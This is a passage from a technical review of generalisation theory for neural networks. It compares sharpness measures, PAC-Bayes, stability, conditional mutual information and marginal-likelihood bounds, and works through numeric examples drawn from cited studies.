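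*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* builds on a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that the largest curvature often hovers around 2/η, and frequently exceeds it, while the training loss continues to fall. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. If a network trains there, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the threshold 2/η from 200 to 2,000, and the largest curvature can rise tenfold with it. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, so its threshold applies to the adjusted curvature, and the ordinary curvature can settle at a different level.

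The 2026 study trained GPT-2 small from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. It varied the learning rate and batch size for SGD and for SGD with momentum, and also the weight decay for AdamW, a version of Adam. Ordinary sharpness did not reliably predict the generalisation gap. Under AdamW, the two were strongly negatively correlated, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

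The study proposes a different measure, the sharpness dimension, which uses the curvature in every direction. For each direction, the study calculates ln|1 − ηλ|, which is positive if a step stretches distances and negative if it shrinks them. It then sorts these numbers from largest to smallest and adds them until the next one would make the total negative. The sharpness dimension is the number of terms added, plus their total divided by the absolute value of the next term.

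If the sorted numbers are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.3 and adding the fourth makes the total negative, so the sharpness dimension is 3 + 0.3/0.5 = 3.6. The idea is that at the edge of stability the optimiser keeps moving within a set of weights instead of settling at one point, and the sharpness dimension limits how complex that set can be.

In the GPT-2 experiments, versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimisers. The sharpness dimension also had the strongest correlation of the measures tested on an MNIST network with 12,960 weights, which was small enough to calculate every curvature. On a larger MNIST network, it did best when all the settings were ranked together, but it had no advantage when only the learning rate or only the batch size changed.

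That pattern calls for caution because the formula contains the learning rate η, so part of the correlation could come from η rather than from the trained network. Similarly, the depth scores in the 2019 study came partly from how the formulas treated the number of layers. Even for AdamW, the calculation uses |1 − ηλ|, which describes a step of plain gradient descent. Because the study analysed each optimiser separately, it also doesn't show whether the sharpness dimension would correctly rank a network trained with SGD against one trained with AdamW.

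The study also proves a bound on the largest gap over the whole set of weights that the optimiser visits. For a loss between 0 and B, its main term is

2B × √( 4 × (sharpness dimension) × ln(1/r) / n )

where r is a small distance. With 60,000 training examples and r = 0.1, this term alone exceeds B unless the sharpness dimension is below about 1,600. Another term depends on how much information the set of weights contains about the training data, which is hard to calculate. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and smooth training steps, whereas the MNIST experiments used cross-entropy and ReLU networks. The experiments therefore support the sharpness dimension as a predictor, and they do not provide a non-vacuous guarantee.

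### Batch size and optimiser give different answers

Balsubramani separates changes in batch size from changes in optimiser, which earlier studies often mixed. For each kind of change, he trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their sharpness with the gap between test and training cross-entropy. One of the optimisers, Lion, sets each weight's step using only the sign of an averaged gradient.

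| Networks | Largest curvature | Gap in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, batch size 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-20, batch size 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4, batch size 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4, batch size 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |
| Wide-ResNets, SGD with momentum and Adam | 9–103 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Wide-ResNets, Lion | 0.6–1.7 | 0.52–0.58 |

Larger batches led to sharper networks with larger generalisation gaps, as expected if flatter networks generalise better. Across optimisers, the relationship reversed, because the Lion networks were by far the flattest and had the largest gaps.

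The evidence for a reversal is weak. None of the correlations across optimisers on the Wide-ResNets was statistically distinguishable from zero. The apparent reversal also depended on one optimiser, Lion, without which eight of the nine correlations had the expected sign. The safest conclusion is that sharpness did not reliably track the gap across optimisers.

Lion behaves this way because it fitted the training data most tightly. Its training loss was between 0.000006 and 0.00035, compared with about 0.001 for SGD with momentum and 0.003 to 0.004 for Adam. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In a two-class problem, an example classified correctly with probability 0.999 has a loss of 0.001 and a curvature, measured in the network's outputs, of about 0.002. At a probability of 0.99999, both are about 100 times smaller. Extreme confidence therefore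 makes a network look flat, but it also makes the test loss very high on the examples that the network gets wrong.

The choice of gap matters for the same reason. Lion had a much larger gap in cross-entropy than Adam, but its test error was no higher. In a separate comparison on ResNet-20, plain SGD gave the sharpest networks and the smallest gap in cross-entropy, but its test error was 11.5%, against about 9.1% for SGD with momentum. When Balsubramani compared sharpness with test error instead of the gap, eight of the nine correlations across optimisers had the expected sign, but again none was distinguishable from zero.

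Sharpness can also change when the weights are rescaled. In a single trained Wide-ResNet, rescaling the weights without changing the function moved a sharpness statistic based on the logarithms of the largest curvatures by up to 99 units. The statistic's whole range across 12 networks trained with different optimisers was 241 units. Some of the apparent difference between optimisers could therefore come from how each scales the weights.

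Balsubramani also tried to turn flatness into a guarantee. With a prior that has the same variance in every direction and doesn't depend on the data, the divergence is at least

(d/2) × ln( arithmetic mean of 1/λ ÷ geometric mean of 1/λ )

where d is the number of weights. For 1.47 million weights and 50,000 examples, the bound falls below 100% only if the ratio of the two means is below 1.15. If half the directions had four times the curvature of the other half, the ratio would already be 1.25. The largest curvatures that he measured ranged from 0.3 to 81, and every network also had some negative ones, for which the calculation does not work at all. His measurements cover too few directions to settle the exact ratio, but a non-vacuous result would require curvature that is nearly the same across all 1.47 million directions.

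### Do normalised versions repair the fault?

Defenders of these measures argue that the rescaling examples expose careless definitions but don't refute the underlying idea. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight change in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, increasing both weights by 10% raises the loss by 0.022 whether a is 1 or 10. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes a more general approach, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the network's predictions. It cites a 2023 analysis by Kristiadi and colleagues, which shows that any network's geometry is invariant if one states how distances are measured and transforms that measure consistently along with the weights.

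PAC-Bayes bounds need the same correction. In the two-weight network, if the posterior is centred on (1, 1) and the prior on zero, both with variance 1 for each weight, the divergence between them is 1. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 in every draw from the posterior leaves the function each draw computes unchanged, but raises the divergence to 99. With 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root penalty rises from 6 to 23 percentage points for the same randomised predictor.

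*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) proposes comparing the two distributions only after converting the weights to a form that does not change under rescaling. This conversion cannot increase the divergence, so the new bound is at least as tight as the old one. It removes one source of looseness but doesn't guarantee that the remaining divergence tracks the true risk.

Another option is to combine sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other, so a measure that includes both is more robust. This works well in a scale-invariant network, because making the weights 10 times as large multiplies the squared norm by 100 and divides the curvature by 100. It does not work for every rescaling, since in the two-weight network, going from a = 1 to a = 10 multiplies both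 the squared norm and the sharpness by 50.

Normalising does make measures more stable, as shown by the low spread score of the PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to each weight. Zhang and Louis welcome such corrections, but reply that they also tested normalised and margin-based versions and still found reversals.

The evidence on whether sharpness tracks generalisation is less favourable to the defence. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several definitions of adaptive sharpness on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on pretrained models, including the language model BERT, after further training on new tasks. Adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated better with training choices such as the learning rate, which correlated positively with generalisation in some set-ups and negatively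 in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training data.

This may also explain why sharpness relative to weight size, the best measure in the 2019 study, predicted generalisation much better when the learning rate changed than when the optimiser changed. If sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, it will predict generalisation only where the learning rate does. The norm of a support vector machine has the same limitation.

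*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how evenly curvature is spread across directions instead of how large it is, so multiplying all the curvatures by the same number does not change the measure. It reports that the measure correlates strongly with generalisation. It also notes that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for predicting generalisation, because the many invariant measures differ in how well they predict it.

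Balsubramani gives an example of that difference. He measured curvature with respect to the network's outputs instead of its weights, so that no rescaling could affect it, and compared plain SGD against two forms of momentum on ResNet-20. At a batch size of 32, this curvature correlated at about 0.6 with the gap in cross-entropy, in the direction that the flatness argument predicts. At a batch size of 8,192, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76. The large-batch networks were still far from fitting their training data, with losses between 0.62 and 1.28. Curvature rose with the training loss at both batch sizes, but a higher training loss went with a larger gap at the small batch size and a smaller gap at the large one.

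## Bounds computed from the training run

The norm and flatness measures above depend on the final weights, so a change of optimiser can shift them even when test error barely changes. Researchers have also tried bounds that account for the training procedure. A stability bound depends on how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. An information bound depends on how much information the trained network contains about its training data. Either kind could in principle change with the optimiser, learning rate and training time only when these affect generalisation.

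### Replacing one training example

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied stability to SGD. Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in a single example. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every test example z,

average of [ loss on z after training on S − loss on z after training on S′ ] ≤ ε

where the average is over the algorithm's own random choices.

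A stable algorithm has a small average generalisation gap. If we replace the i-th training example with a fresh one from the same distribution and train on the new set, the new network's average loss on the fresh example equals the original network's average loss on its i-th example. The original network never saw the fresh example, so its loss there is a test loss. The two training sets differ in only one example, so by stability the two networks' average losses on the fresh example differ by at most ε. The same argument applies to all n examples, so the average gap is at most ε.

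For SGD, we need to limit how far apart the two networks drift when they make the same random choices. If SGD uses one example per step, it picks the replaced example with probability 1/n at each step. When it does, the networks move apart by at most 2ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the largest possible gradient. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, the other steps never increase the distance. Adding up the steps gives the convex bound mentioned earlier, (2L²/n) × (sum of the learning rates). If the loss also has curvature of at least γ in every direction, the bound is 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts.

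### Learning rates and training time in deep networks

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so ordinary steps can also push the two networks apart, by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ, where β limits the curvature. Hardt and colleagues control this growth by assuming that the learning rate at step t is at most c/t. For a loss between 0 and 1 and T steps, they prove

ε ≤ (1 + 1/βc)/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

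The proof uses the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first samples the replaced example. By then the learning rate has fallen, which limits how far the two networks can diverge.

The bound is very sensitive to the curvature. With 50,000 examples, 50 passes through the data (T = 2.5 million) and c = L = 1, the bound is 0.09 for β = 1 and about 15 for β = 10. The required learning rates are also unrealistic, since c = 1 means a rate of 0.00002 by the end of the first pass. A constant rate of 0.01 for all 50 passes would require c = 25,000, which would make the bound about 50.

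Uniform stability cannot give a useful bound for networks that can fit random labels, even with a better proof. Its parameter ε is the same for true and random labels, so an average generalisation gap of about 0.9 on random CIFAR-10 labels means that ε is at least about 0.9 on true labels too.

Hardt and colleagues also measured stability directly, by replacing one training example and training again with the same random seed. They did this for image networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for a small language model. The distance between the weights from the two runs grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so they call their bounds pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap often rose together.

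Some trends also matched the theory. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. However, the networks were compared after the same number of epochs, so part of the effect could arise because those with lower learning rates had fitted less of the data. Dropout reduces L and weight decay reduces β, so both lower the bound. Most norm measures in the 2019 comparison moved in the opposite direction to the gap when dropout changed.

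The theory covers some optimisers much better than others. Full-batch gradient descent uses the replaced example at every step, so the argument that relies on first using it late in training does not apply. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for this method on non-convex losses. They also left momentum as an open question and warned that it might speed up training but harm generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses that question.

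### What the weights reveal about the data

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, replace worst-case stability with an average over the actual data distribution. The mutual information I(S; W) is the amount that knowing the trained weights W tells us about the training set S. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. They prove

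|average gap| ≤ √( 2σ² × I(S; W) / n )

where σ limits how widely the loss on a random example can vary. For an error between 0 and 1, σ is ½ and the right-hand side becomes √( I(S; W) / 2n ).

This bound closely resembles the PAC-Bayes bound. I(S; W) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of weights after training on a particular dataset and that distribution averaged over all datasets. The averaged distribution is the prior that minimises the expected divergence, but calculating it requires knowing the data distribution. If I(S; W) is 5,000 nats and there are 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is 0.22, about the same as for a PAC-Bayes divergence of 5,000.

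Mutual information can also be infinite for an algorithm that generalises well. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of an algorithm that outputs the average of its data. A single real number can contain infinite information, and so can the average of several. SGD has the same problem when its weights are real numbers and its random seed is fixed. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) gives a smaller bound by measuring the information about one training example at a time.

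### A coin toss for each pair

Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid infinite values by asking only whether someone could recognise the training examples:

1. Draw n pairs of examples from the data distribution.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which example to train on. The other one is a "ghost".
3. Train the network, then measure how much it reveals about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs.

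The result is the conditional mutual information (CMI). Each toss contains one bit, so the CMI is at most n bits, or n ln 2 nats. For errors between 0 and 1, they prove

|average gap| ≤ √( 2 × CMI / n )

average true risk ≤ 2 × (average training error) + 3 × CMI / n

Suppose an algorithm's output reveals 500 of its 50,000 training examples and nothing about the rest. The CMI is then 500 bits, or 347 nats. The first bound limits the generalisation gap to 12 percentage points. If there are no training errors, the second limits the true risk to 2.1%.

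### Looking only at the errors

For networks trained by SGD with a fixed seed, information bounds based on the weights are still vacuous. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) therefore uses only the network's losses on each pair of examples, one of which was used for training. The "evaluated" information these losses contain about which example was used is never larger than the information in the weights, and is often much smaller. If the network classifies both examples correctly, the two losses are the same and give little information about which one it trained on.

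Hellström and Durisi prove several bounds that use the average information per pair, B. The table gives their values for a network that makes no training errors and misclassifies 5% of ghosts, assuming for simplicity that every ghost is equally likely to be misclassified. Any misclassified example must be the ghost in its pair, so B = 0.05 × ln 2 = 0.035 nats.

| Bound | Formula with no training errors | Value |
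|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | B / ln 2 | 5.0% |
| Binary KL | 2 − 2e^(−B) | 6.8% |
| Square root | √(2B) | 26.3% |

The interpolation bound equals the true error in this example, but only because B already contains that error. Estimating B requires counting the network's mistakes on the ghosts, which are labelled examples left out of training, so the result is in effect a held-out test.

Hellström and Durisi obtained non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks. One was a convolutional network trained with Adam on between 75 and 4,000 images to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. The interpolation bound was the tightest up to 1,000 images, but it did not apply at 4,000 because some of the networks misclassified some training images. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with SGD on CIFAR-10, the binary KL bound was much tighter than the square-root bound.

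They also trained a network with noise added to every SGD step, which let them compare the evaluated bounds with an older one based on the weights. The older bound was lower in the first few epochs but higher later in training. They report that the evaluated bounds also remained accurate with randomised labels and with different widths, depths and learning rates. This accuracy is expected, because errors on ghosts should follow test error in any training setting, whatever caused the network to generalise.

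### Averages instead of guarantees for one network

Most of these bounds limit only the average gap over possible training sets. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the probability of the gap exceeding t is at most (3 × CMI + 2)/(t²n). In the example with 500 revealed training examples, the average gap is at most 12 points, but the limit that holds with 95% probability is 65 points.

Hellström and Durisi prove bounds that depend much less steeply on the confidence level. However, these bounds use the information in all the losses at once, which is harder to estimate than the information in one pair at a time. They also bound the error on the ghost samples, so bounding the true risk takes a further step.

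The evaluated bounds also need twice as many labelled examples as the network trains on, and estimating the information requires training several networks with different coin tosses. With that many extra labelled examples, one could instead compute a test-set bound, which needs only one trained network and holds with high probability.

### Following learning rate and batch size

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, return to the information in the weights. To keep it finite, they analyse an altered copy of the trained network. They shift its weights by an amount that can depend on everything in the training run, then add normal noise. Both changes exist only in the proof. Their bound on the average gap has three ingredients:

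- The trajectory term limits the information left in the altered weights.
- The penalty term is the change in training loss caused by the shift, minus the change in loss on new data.
- The flatness term accounts for the noise and depends on the curvature of the loss.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. Each setting had six networks, each trained on a different sixth of the training images. The generalisation gap was measured in cross-entropy, and networks with less than 95% training accuracy were excluded. The table shows whether each quantity changed in the same direction as the measured gap.

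| Quantity | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bound | yes | yes |
| Trajectory term | yes | no |
| Penalty term | yes | yes |
| Flatness term | mostly | mostly |

An earlier bound by Wang and Mao rose as the batch size fell, while the true generalisation gap shrank. The new bound tested by Peng and colleagues was also much tighter, only slightly above the measured gap. It followed the gap when they changed the amount of training data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay, whereas some older bounds did not reflect the benefit of stronger weight decay.

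The trajectory term rises with the learning rate, although the true generalisation gap falls. Peng and colleagues suggest that a higher rate makes the final weights vary more between runs, and that this outweighs the improvement in flatness. In 2015, Hardt and colleagues found that the gap rose with the learning rate, but they did not require their networks to fit the training data to the same degree. A stability bound proportional to the learning rate would therefore have matched the trend in their experiments but not in those of Peng and colleagues.

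The wrong trend hardly affects the final bound, because the trajectory and flatness terms are multiplied together and their product is tiny. Almost all of the bound's value comes from the penalty term, which depends heavily on the average gradient over new data. Peng and colleagues had to estimate that gradient from held-out images. They call this the bound's main limitation and note that it prevents the bound from certifying a network using training data alone.

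The penalty term also explains why the bound tracks the true gap so well. By definition, the penalty equals the trained network's average gap minus the shifted network's average gap. In the main experiments, Peng and colleagues chose a setting that puts nearly all the emphasis on removing information, so the shift moves each network's weights almost all the way to their average over all training sets. That average does not depend on any one training set, so its expected gap is zero. The penalty is therefore close to the true gap itself, measured on held-out data.

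The theorem covers both SGD and Adam, but the experiments used only SGD with momentum, so they do not show how the bound changes with the optimiser.

### Three optimisers on a linear problem

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, compares optimisers directly, using a stability "certificate" that anyone can calculate during training. Let D be the distance between two models trained on datasets that differ in one example. If each step satisfies

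new D ≤ a × (old D) + b

then a describes how the step magnifies or shrinks the existing difference, and b is the new difference it adds. Starting from zero and applying this rule at every step gives the certificate. With b = 0.01 and a = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. With a = 1.1, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps.

Katende tested the certificate on linear regression with 256 examples and 512 weights, averaging over five seeds. Errors are mean squared errors.

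| Optimiser | Certificate | Test error | Test error minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000093 | 0.0604 | −0.004 |
| Full gradient descent | 0.022 | 0.0604 | −0.004 |
| Adam | 28.3 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The certificate is correctly highest for Adam, which generalised far worse. But it differs by a factor of 240 between SGD and gradient descent, which had the same test error. This makes it fragile by Zhang and Louis's standard. The factor exaggerates the practical problem, because both certificates are small and differ by only about 0.02.

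The comparison is weak evidence about optimisers in general. Katende did not tune Adam and warns against concluding that it is inferior. The calculation also differed between the optimisers, since *a* was exact for gradient descent, approximate for SGD and fixed at 1 for Adam. Each run replaced one chosen example, but a guarantee would have to hold for the worst possible replacement.

The table also suggests that only Adam fitted the training data. Its training error was close to zero, while SGD and gradient descent had training errors of about 0.064, close to the 0.0625 variance of the label noise. When Katende shuffled the training labels, the test error of gradient descent stayed at 0.060. It should have risen if the model had learned a useful relationship between inputs and labels. SGD and gradient descent probably had small gaps because they had learned very little, so the test does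 not show how the certificate behaves when two optimisers both fit the data and generalise well.

Katende also argues that stability cannot explain every case of good generalisation. In some linear problems, a model fits noisy data perfectly and still has low risk, even though replacing one training example substantially changes its predictions on rare inputs. Those inputs hardly affect the average error, but they keep the certificate large.

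### Information bounds can fail on convex problems

An algorithm can also memorise its training data without generalising badly. Suppose each example is a list of a million numbers, each +0.001 or −0.001 at random, and the algorithm outputs the average of 1,000 examples. The loss is a quarter of the squared distance between the output and an example, so it lies between 0 and 1. This loss is convex, and gradient descent would find the same average.

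The average generalisation gap is 1/(2n), or 0.0005. Yet the output identifies every training example, because its inner product with an example is about 0.001 for a training example and about 0 for a ghost, with random variation of only 0.00003. The CMI therefore takes its maximum value, n ln 2, and the square-root bound is 1.18. With more examples, the gap shrinks but the bound stays at 1.18, provided the lists grow long enough for the examples to remain identifiable.

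More general results show that this limitation is serious. As Peng and colleagues recount, Haghifam and colleagues found convex problems in 2023 on which gradient descent generalises well but many information bounds do not shrink as data are added. These bounds include PAC-Bayes bounds, ordinary and conditional mutual information (CMI) bounds, and versions that add Gaussian noise to the weights. In 2024, Attias and colleagues proved that on some convex problems every sufficiently accurate algorithm must have high CMI, so changing the optimiser would not help.

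Wang and Mao replied in 2024 by combining CMI with stability. Peng and colleagues offer a simpler version, which compares the trained weights with a nearby set that contains no information about one chosen example. To construct it, they average the trained weights over all possible replacements for that example. If the algorithm is stable, the trained weights are close to this average, so moving between them changes the loss only slightly. Repeating the argument for each example gives

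average gap ≤ 8L²η√T + 8L²ηT/n

for T steps of gradient descent at learning rate η. With suitable choices of T and η, the excess risk, meaning the true risk above the lowest achievable, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the rate that stability theory had already established.

The information term in this argument is zero, so the bound comes entirely from stability. The reply restores a useful guarantee for convex problems, but not for deep networks trained by full gradient descent, for which Hardt and colleagues could not prove stability.

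## A bound from the chance that random weights fit the data

The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis leaves out the training process, which stability and information bounds are meant to account for. It depends mainly on P, the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. The larger P is, the lower the error the bound guarantees for a typical function that fits the data.

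### The theorem and the predictor it covers

The theorem is for problems with two classes. Before seeing the data, fix a probability distribution over functions, such as the one that results from drawing a network's weights at random. P is the total probability of the functions that fit all n training examples. Now draw a function h from those that fit, in proportion to their original probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and at least 1 − γ over the draw of h,

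−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

For small errors, the left-hand side is close to R(h), so the bound is roughly ln(1/P)/n. The theorem also assumes that at least one available function has zero true risk.

A simplified proof starts from the fact that a function with true risk R fits n independent examples with probability (1 − R)^n. Averaged over training sets, the functions that fit despite having a risk above R therefore have a total probability of at most (1 − R)^n. That total exceeds (1 − R)^n/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets. For all other training sets, these functions make up at most (1 − R)^n/(δP) of the probability of the functions that fit. Setting this bound equal to γ and solving for R gives the theorem without the ln n and with n in place of n − 1. The theorem needs these two small corrections because P depends on the sample, so R can't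 be fixed in advance.

Suppose n = 10,000 and ln(1/P) = 1,000, so P is about 10^(−434). With δ = γ = 0.05, the numerator is 1,015 and the right-hand side is 0.1015, so the error of h is below 9.7%.

This theorem is closely related to the PAC-Bayes inequality. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit the data, so its training error is zero and its divergence from the prior is exactly ln(1/P). The usual inequality bounds the average error of functions drawn from this posterior. The theorem instead bounds the error of most individual draws, which adds a small ln(1/γ) term.

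No other posterior with zero training error has a smaller divergence from the same prior. This helps explain why the bound can be much smaller than bounds based on adding normal noise to one trained network. A normal posterior covers the region around a single solution, while this one covers every setting of the weights that fits the data, including all the copies of a solution that come from reordering its hidden units. Valle-Pérez and Louis also prove that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them.

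The guarantee covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not the network that SGD or Adam produces. Drawing such a function by trying random weights until some fit is impossible in practice, because it would take about 10^434 attempts in the example above.

### Why harder data raise the bound

Random labels make this bound vacuous for the same reason they make the bit-counting bound vacuous. The probabilities of all 2^n labellings add up to 1, so nearly all of them are tiny. For nearly all random labellings of 10,000 images, ln(1/P) is at least about 6,925, and the bound is at least 50%.

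The bound is better for real labels only if random networks are more likely to produce them. At ln(1/P) = 3,000, the bound is 26%, and at 1,000 it is 9.7%. Random networks are more likely to produce labellings that give similar images the same label. Suppose a network has one output, whose sign gives the label, and that over random weights the outputs for two images follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The chance that both outputs are positive is 43%, while the chance that the first is positive and the second negative is 7%. If similar images often have different labels, because the task is hard or the labels are noisy, these lower probabilities compound and P falls.

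### Estimating P with a Gaussian process

To estimate P, Valle-Pérez and Louis use the limit of very wide networks. Each output of such a network is a sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution. This is called a Gaussian process, and a table of covariances between pairs of images, the kernel, describes it completely. The calculation has two steps:

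1. Find the kernel. Fully connected networks have an exact formula. For other architectures, the researchers draw random networks, a tenth as many as there are training images, and average the products of their last hidden-layer responses to each pair of images.
2. Calculate the probability that n normal variables with these covariances all have the signs that the labels require. This has no formula, so they use expectation propagation, a standard approximation that replaces each yes-or-no condition with a smooth normal factor.

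Neither step has a guaranteed limit on its error, so the published values are estimates of a valid bound and could be too low. Valle-Pérez and Louis suspect that expectation propagation introduces a systematic error that grows or shrinks as a power of n. However, moderate errors in ln(1/P) don't change the bound much. If the true value in the earlier example were 1,100 instead of 1,000, the bound would be 10.6% instead of 9.7%.

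The second step requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. This limits the method to about 100,000 training examples. The method also applies only to models that fit all their training data, which excludes large language models as people normally train them.

### What ln(1/P) adds up

We can calculate P one example at a time. The probability of fitting n + 1 examples is the probability of fitting the first n, multiplied by the probability that a random function fitting those n also gets the next one right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln(1/P) is roughly the sum of the predictor's errors on each training example just before it learns from that example. Dividing by n gives the predictor's average error over the learning curve, from no data up to n examples.

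Valle-Pérez and Louis use this to prove that if the average error falls as n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, then under mild conditions the bound falls at the same rate and ends up a constant factor above the error. In the simplest case the factor is 1/(1 − a). For example, if the error falls as 1/√n and reaches 4% at 10,000 examples, ln(1/P) is about 800 and the bound is about 8%.

The sum also shows that the marginal-likelihood bound is more like a test of the random fitting function on examples it has not yet used, whereas the learnt-prior bounds described earlier were close to held-out tests of the trained network. The marginal-likelihood bound needs no extra labels, but it is informative about a trained network only if the network and the random function generalise alike.

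### Datasets, learning curves and architectures

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, from small fully connected networks to ResNets and DenseNets, on two-class versions of five image datasets. They trained most of the networks with Adam until the training error reached zero.

The bound followed changes in the data well. With 10,000 training images, it rose with the share of corrupted labels and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, for both a convolutional and a fully connected network. As the training set grew, the bound and the true error fell at similar rates, which depended mostly on the dataset. Fully connected networks were an exception, as their learning curves fell at an unusual rate, which the bound also predicted. The estimated rates correlated well with the measured ones but did not equal them, and expectation propagation is the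 main suspected cause of the difference.

The results for architectures are less clear. The bound correctly predicted that average pooling (averaging neighbouring responses) would beat max pooling (keeping only the largest), and that both would beat no pooling. It also tracked the effect of depth in a convolutional network on MNIST. Among modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, the bound correlated with test error on all five datasets. But the differences in error were small, and the correlation disappeared when the training sets were too small. The main comparison also left out the simplest networks, whose errors the bound sometimes tracked poorly.

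Zhang and Louis later tested the same bound in their fragility audit. For ResNet-50 on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound preserved the order of difficulty and the different slopes of the learning curves, which the PAC-Bayes flatness measure had not. They also applied the bound to their pixel-shuffling test on MNIST, in which the path norm had varied widely. The table gives the results, with ranges of test error over two optimisers and two stopping rules.

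| Network and images | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, one shuffle for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, original images | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, one shuffle for all images | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50, independent shuffles | 44–46% | about 50.4% |

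A fully connected network doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every image changes neither its task nor its bound. ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels, so its error and bound both rise. Independent shuffles destroy most of the information, and both networks' bounds become vacuous. The bound uses only the training images, so the rise for the fully connected network implies that each training image had its own shuffle. A single shuffle for the whole training set would have left that network's bound at 14.2%.

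The bound is non-vacuous and tracks the changes in the data, but on the original images it is four to seven times the true error.

### Does SGD behave like a random draw?

The theorem does not cover trained networks, so the bound's success on them needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that SGD finds each function about as often as random draws of the weights do.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the weights it visits approximates a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would follow the equation for posterior sampling if its gradient noise were constant over time and equally strong in all directions. In real SGD, the noise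 is stronger in some directions than in others.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea for functions. They trained up to a million copies of a fully connected network from different random starting weights, using 10,000 MNIST images labelled as odd or even. They identified each trained network's function by its predictions on 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They also drew a million functions from the Gaussian process conditioned on the same training data, and compared how often each function appeared in the two samples.

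The frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two methods shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with Adam and three other optimisers, with convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

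They explain this by the sizes of regions in weight space. If the region of weights that produces one function is many orders of magnitude larger than the region for another, almost any search is more likely to end in the larger one, whatever its path. If so, the agreement should weaken when the sizes differ less, and it did. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the random draws. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random draws but 24.3% of the SGD runs.

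The agreement on clean data is also less detailed than 913 matching functions might suggest. Mingard and colleagues report that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of separate probabilities for each image. Much of the match could therefore arise because both methods tend to misclassify the same images. The similarity is still real, but it rests on at most 100 error rates for one small test set.

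Other evidence is mixed. According to Mingard and colleagues, earlier comparisons found that Gaussian processes and SGD-trained networks had fairly similar accuracy on standard datasets, including CIFAR-10. But in 2020 Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they approximated the posterior of finite-width networks by random sampling. Valle-Pérez and Louis treat the success of their bound as further support for the sampling hypothesis, but this support is not fully independent, because their paper and the one by Mingard and colleagues rely on the same Gaussian-process approximation. Louis also co-authored both papers and the 2025 audit.

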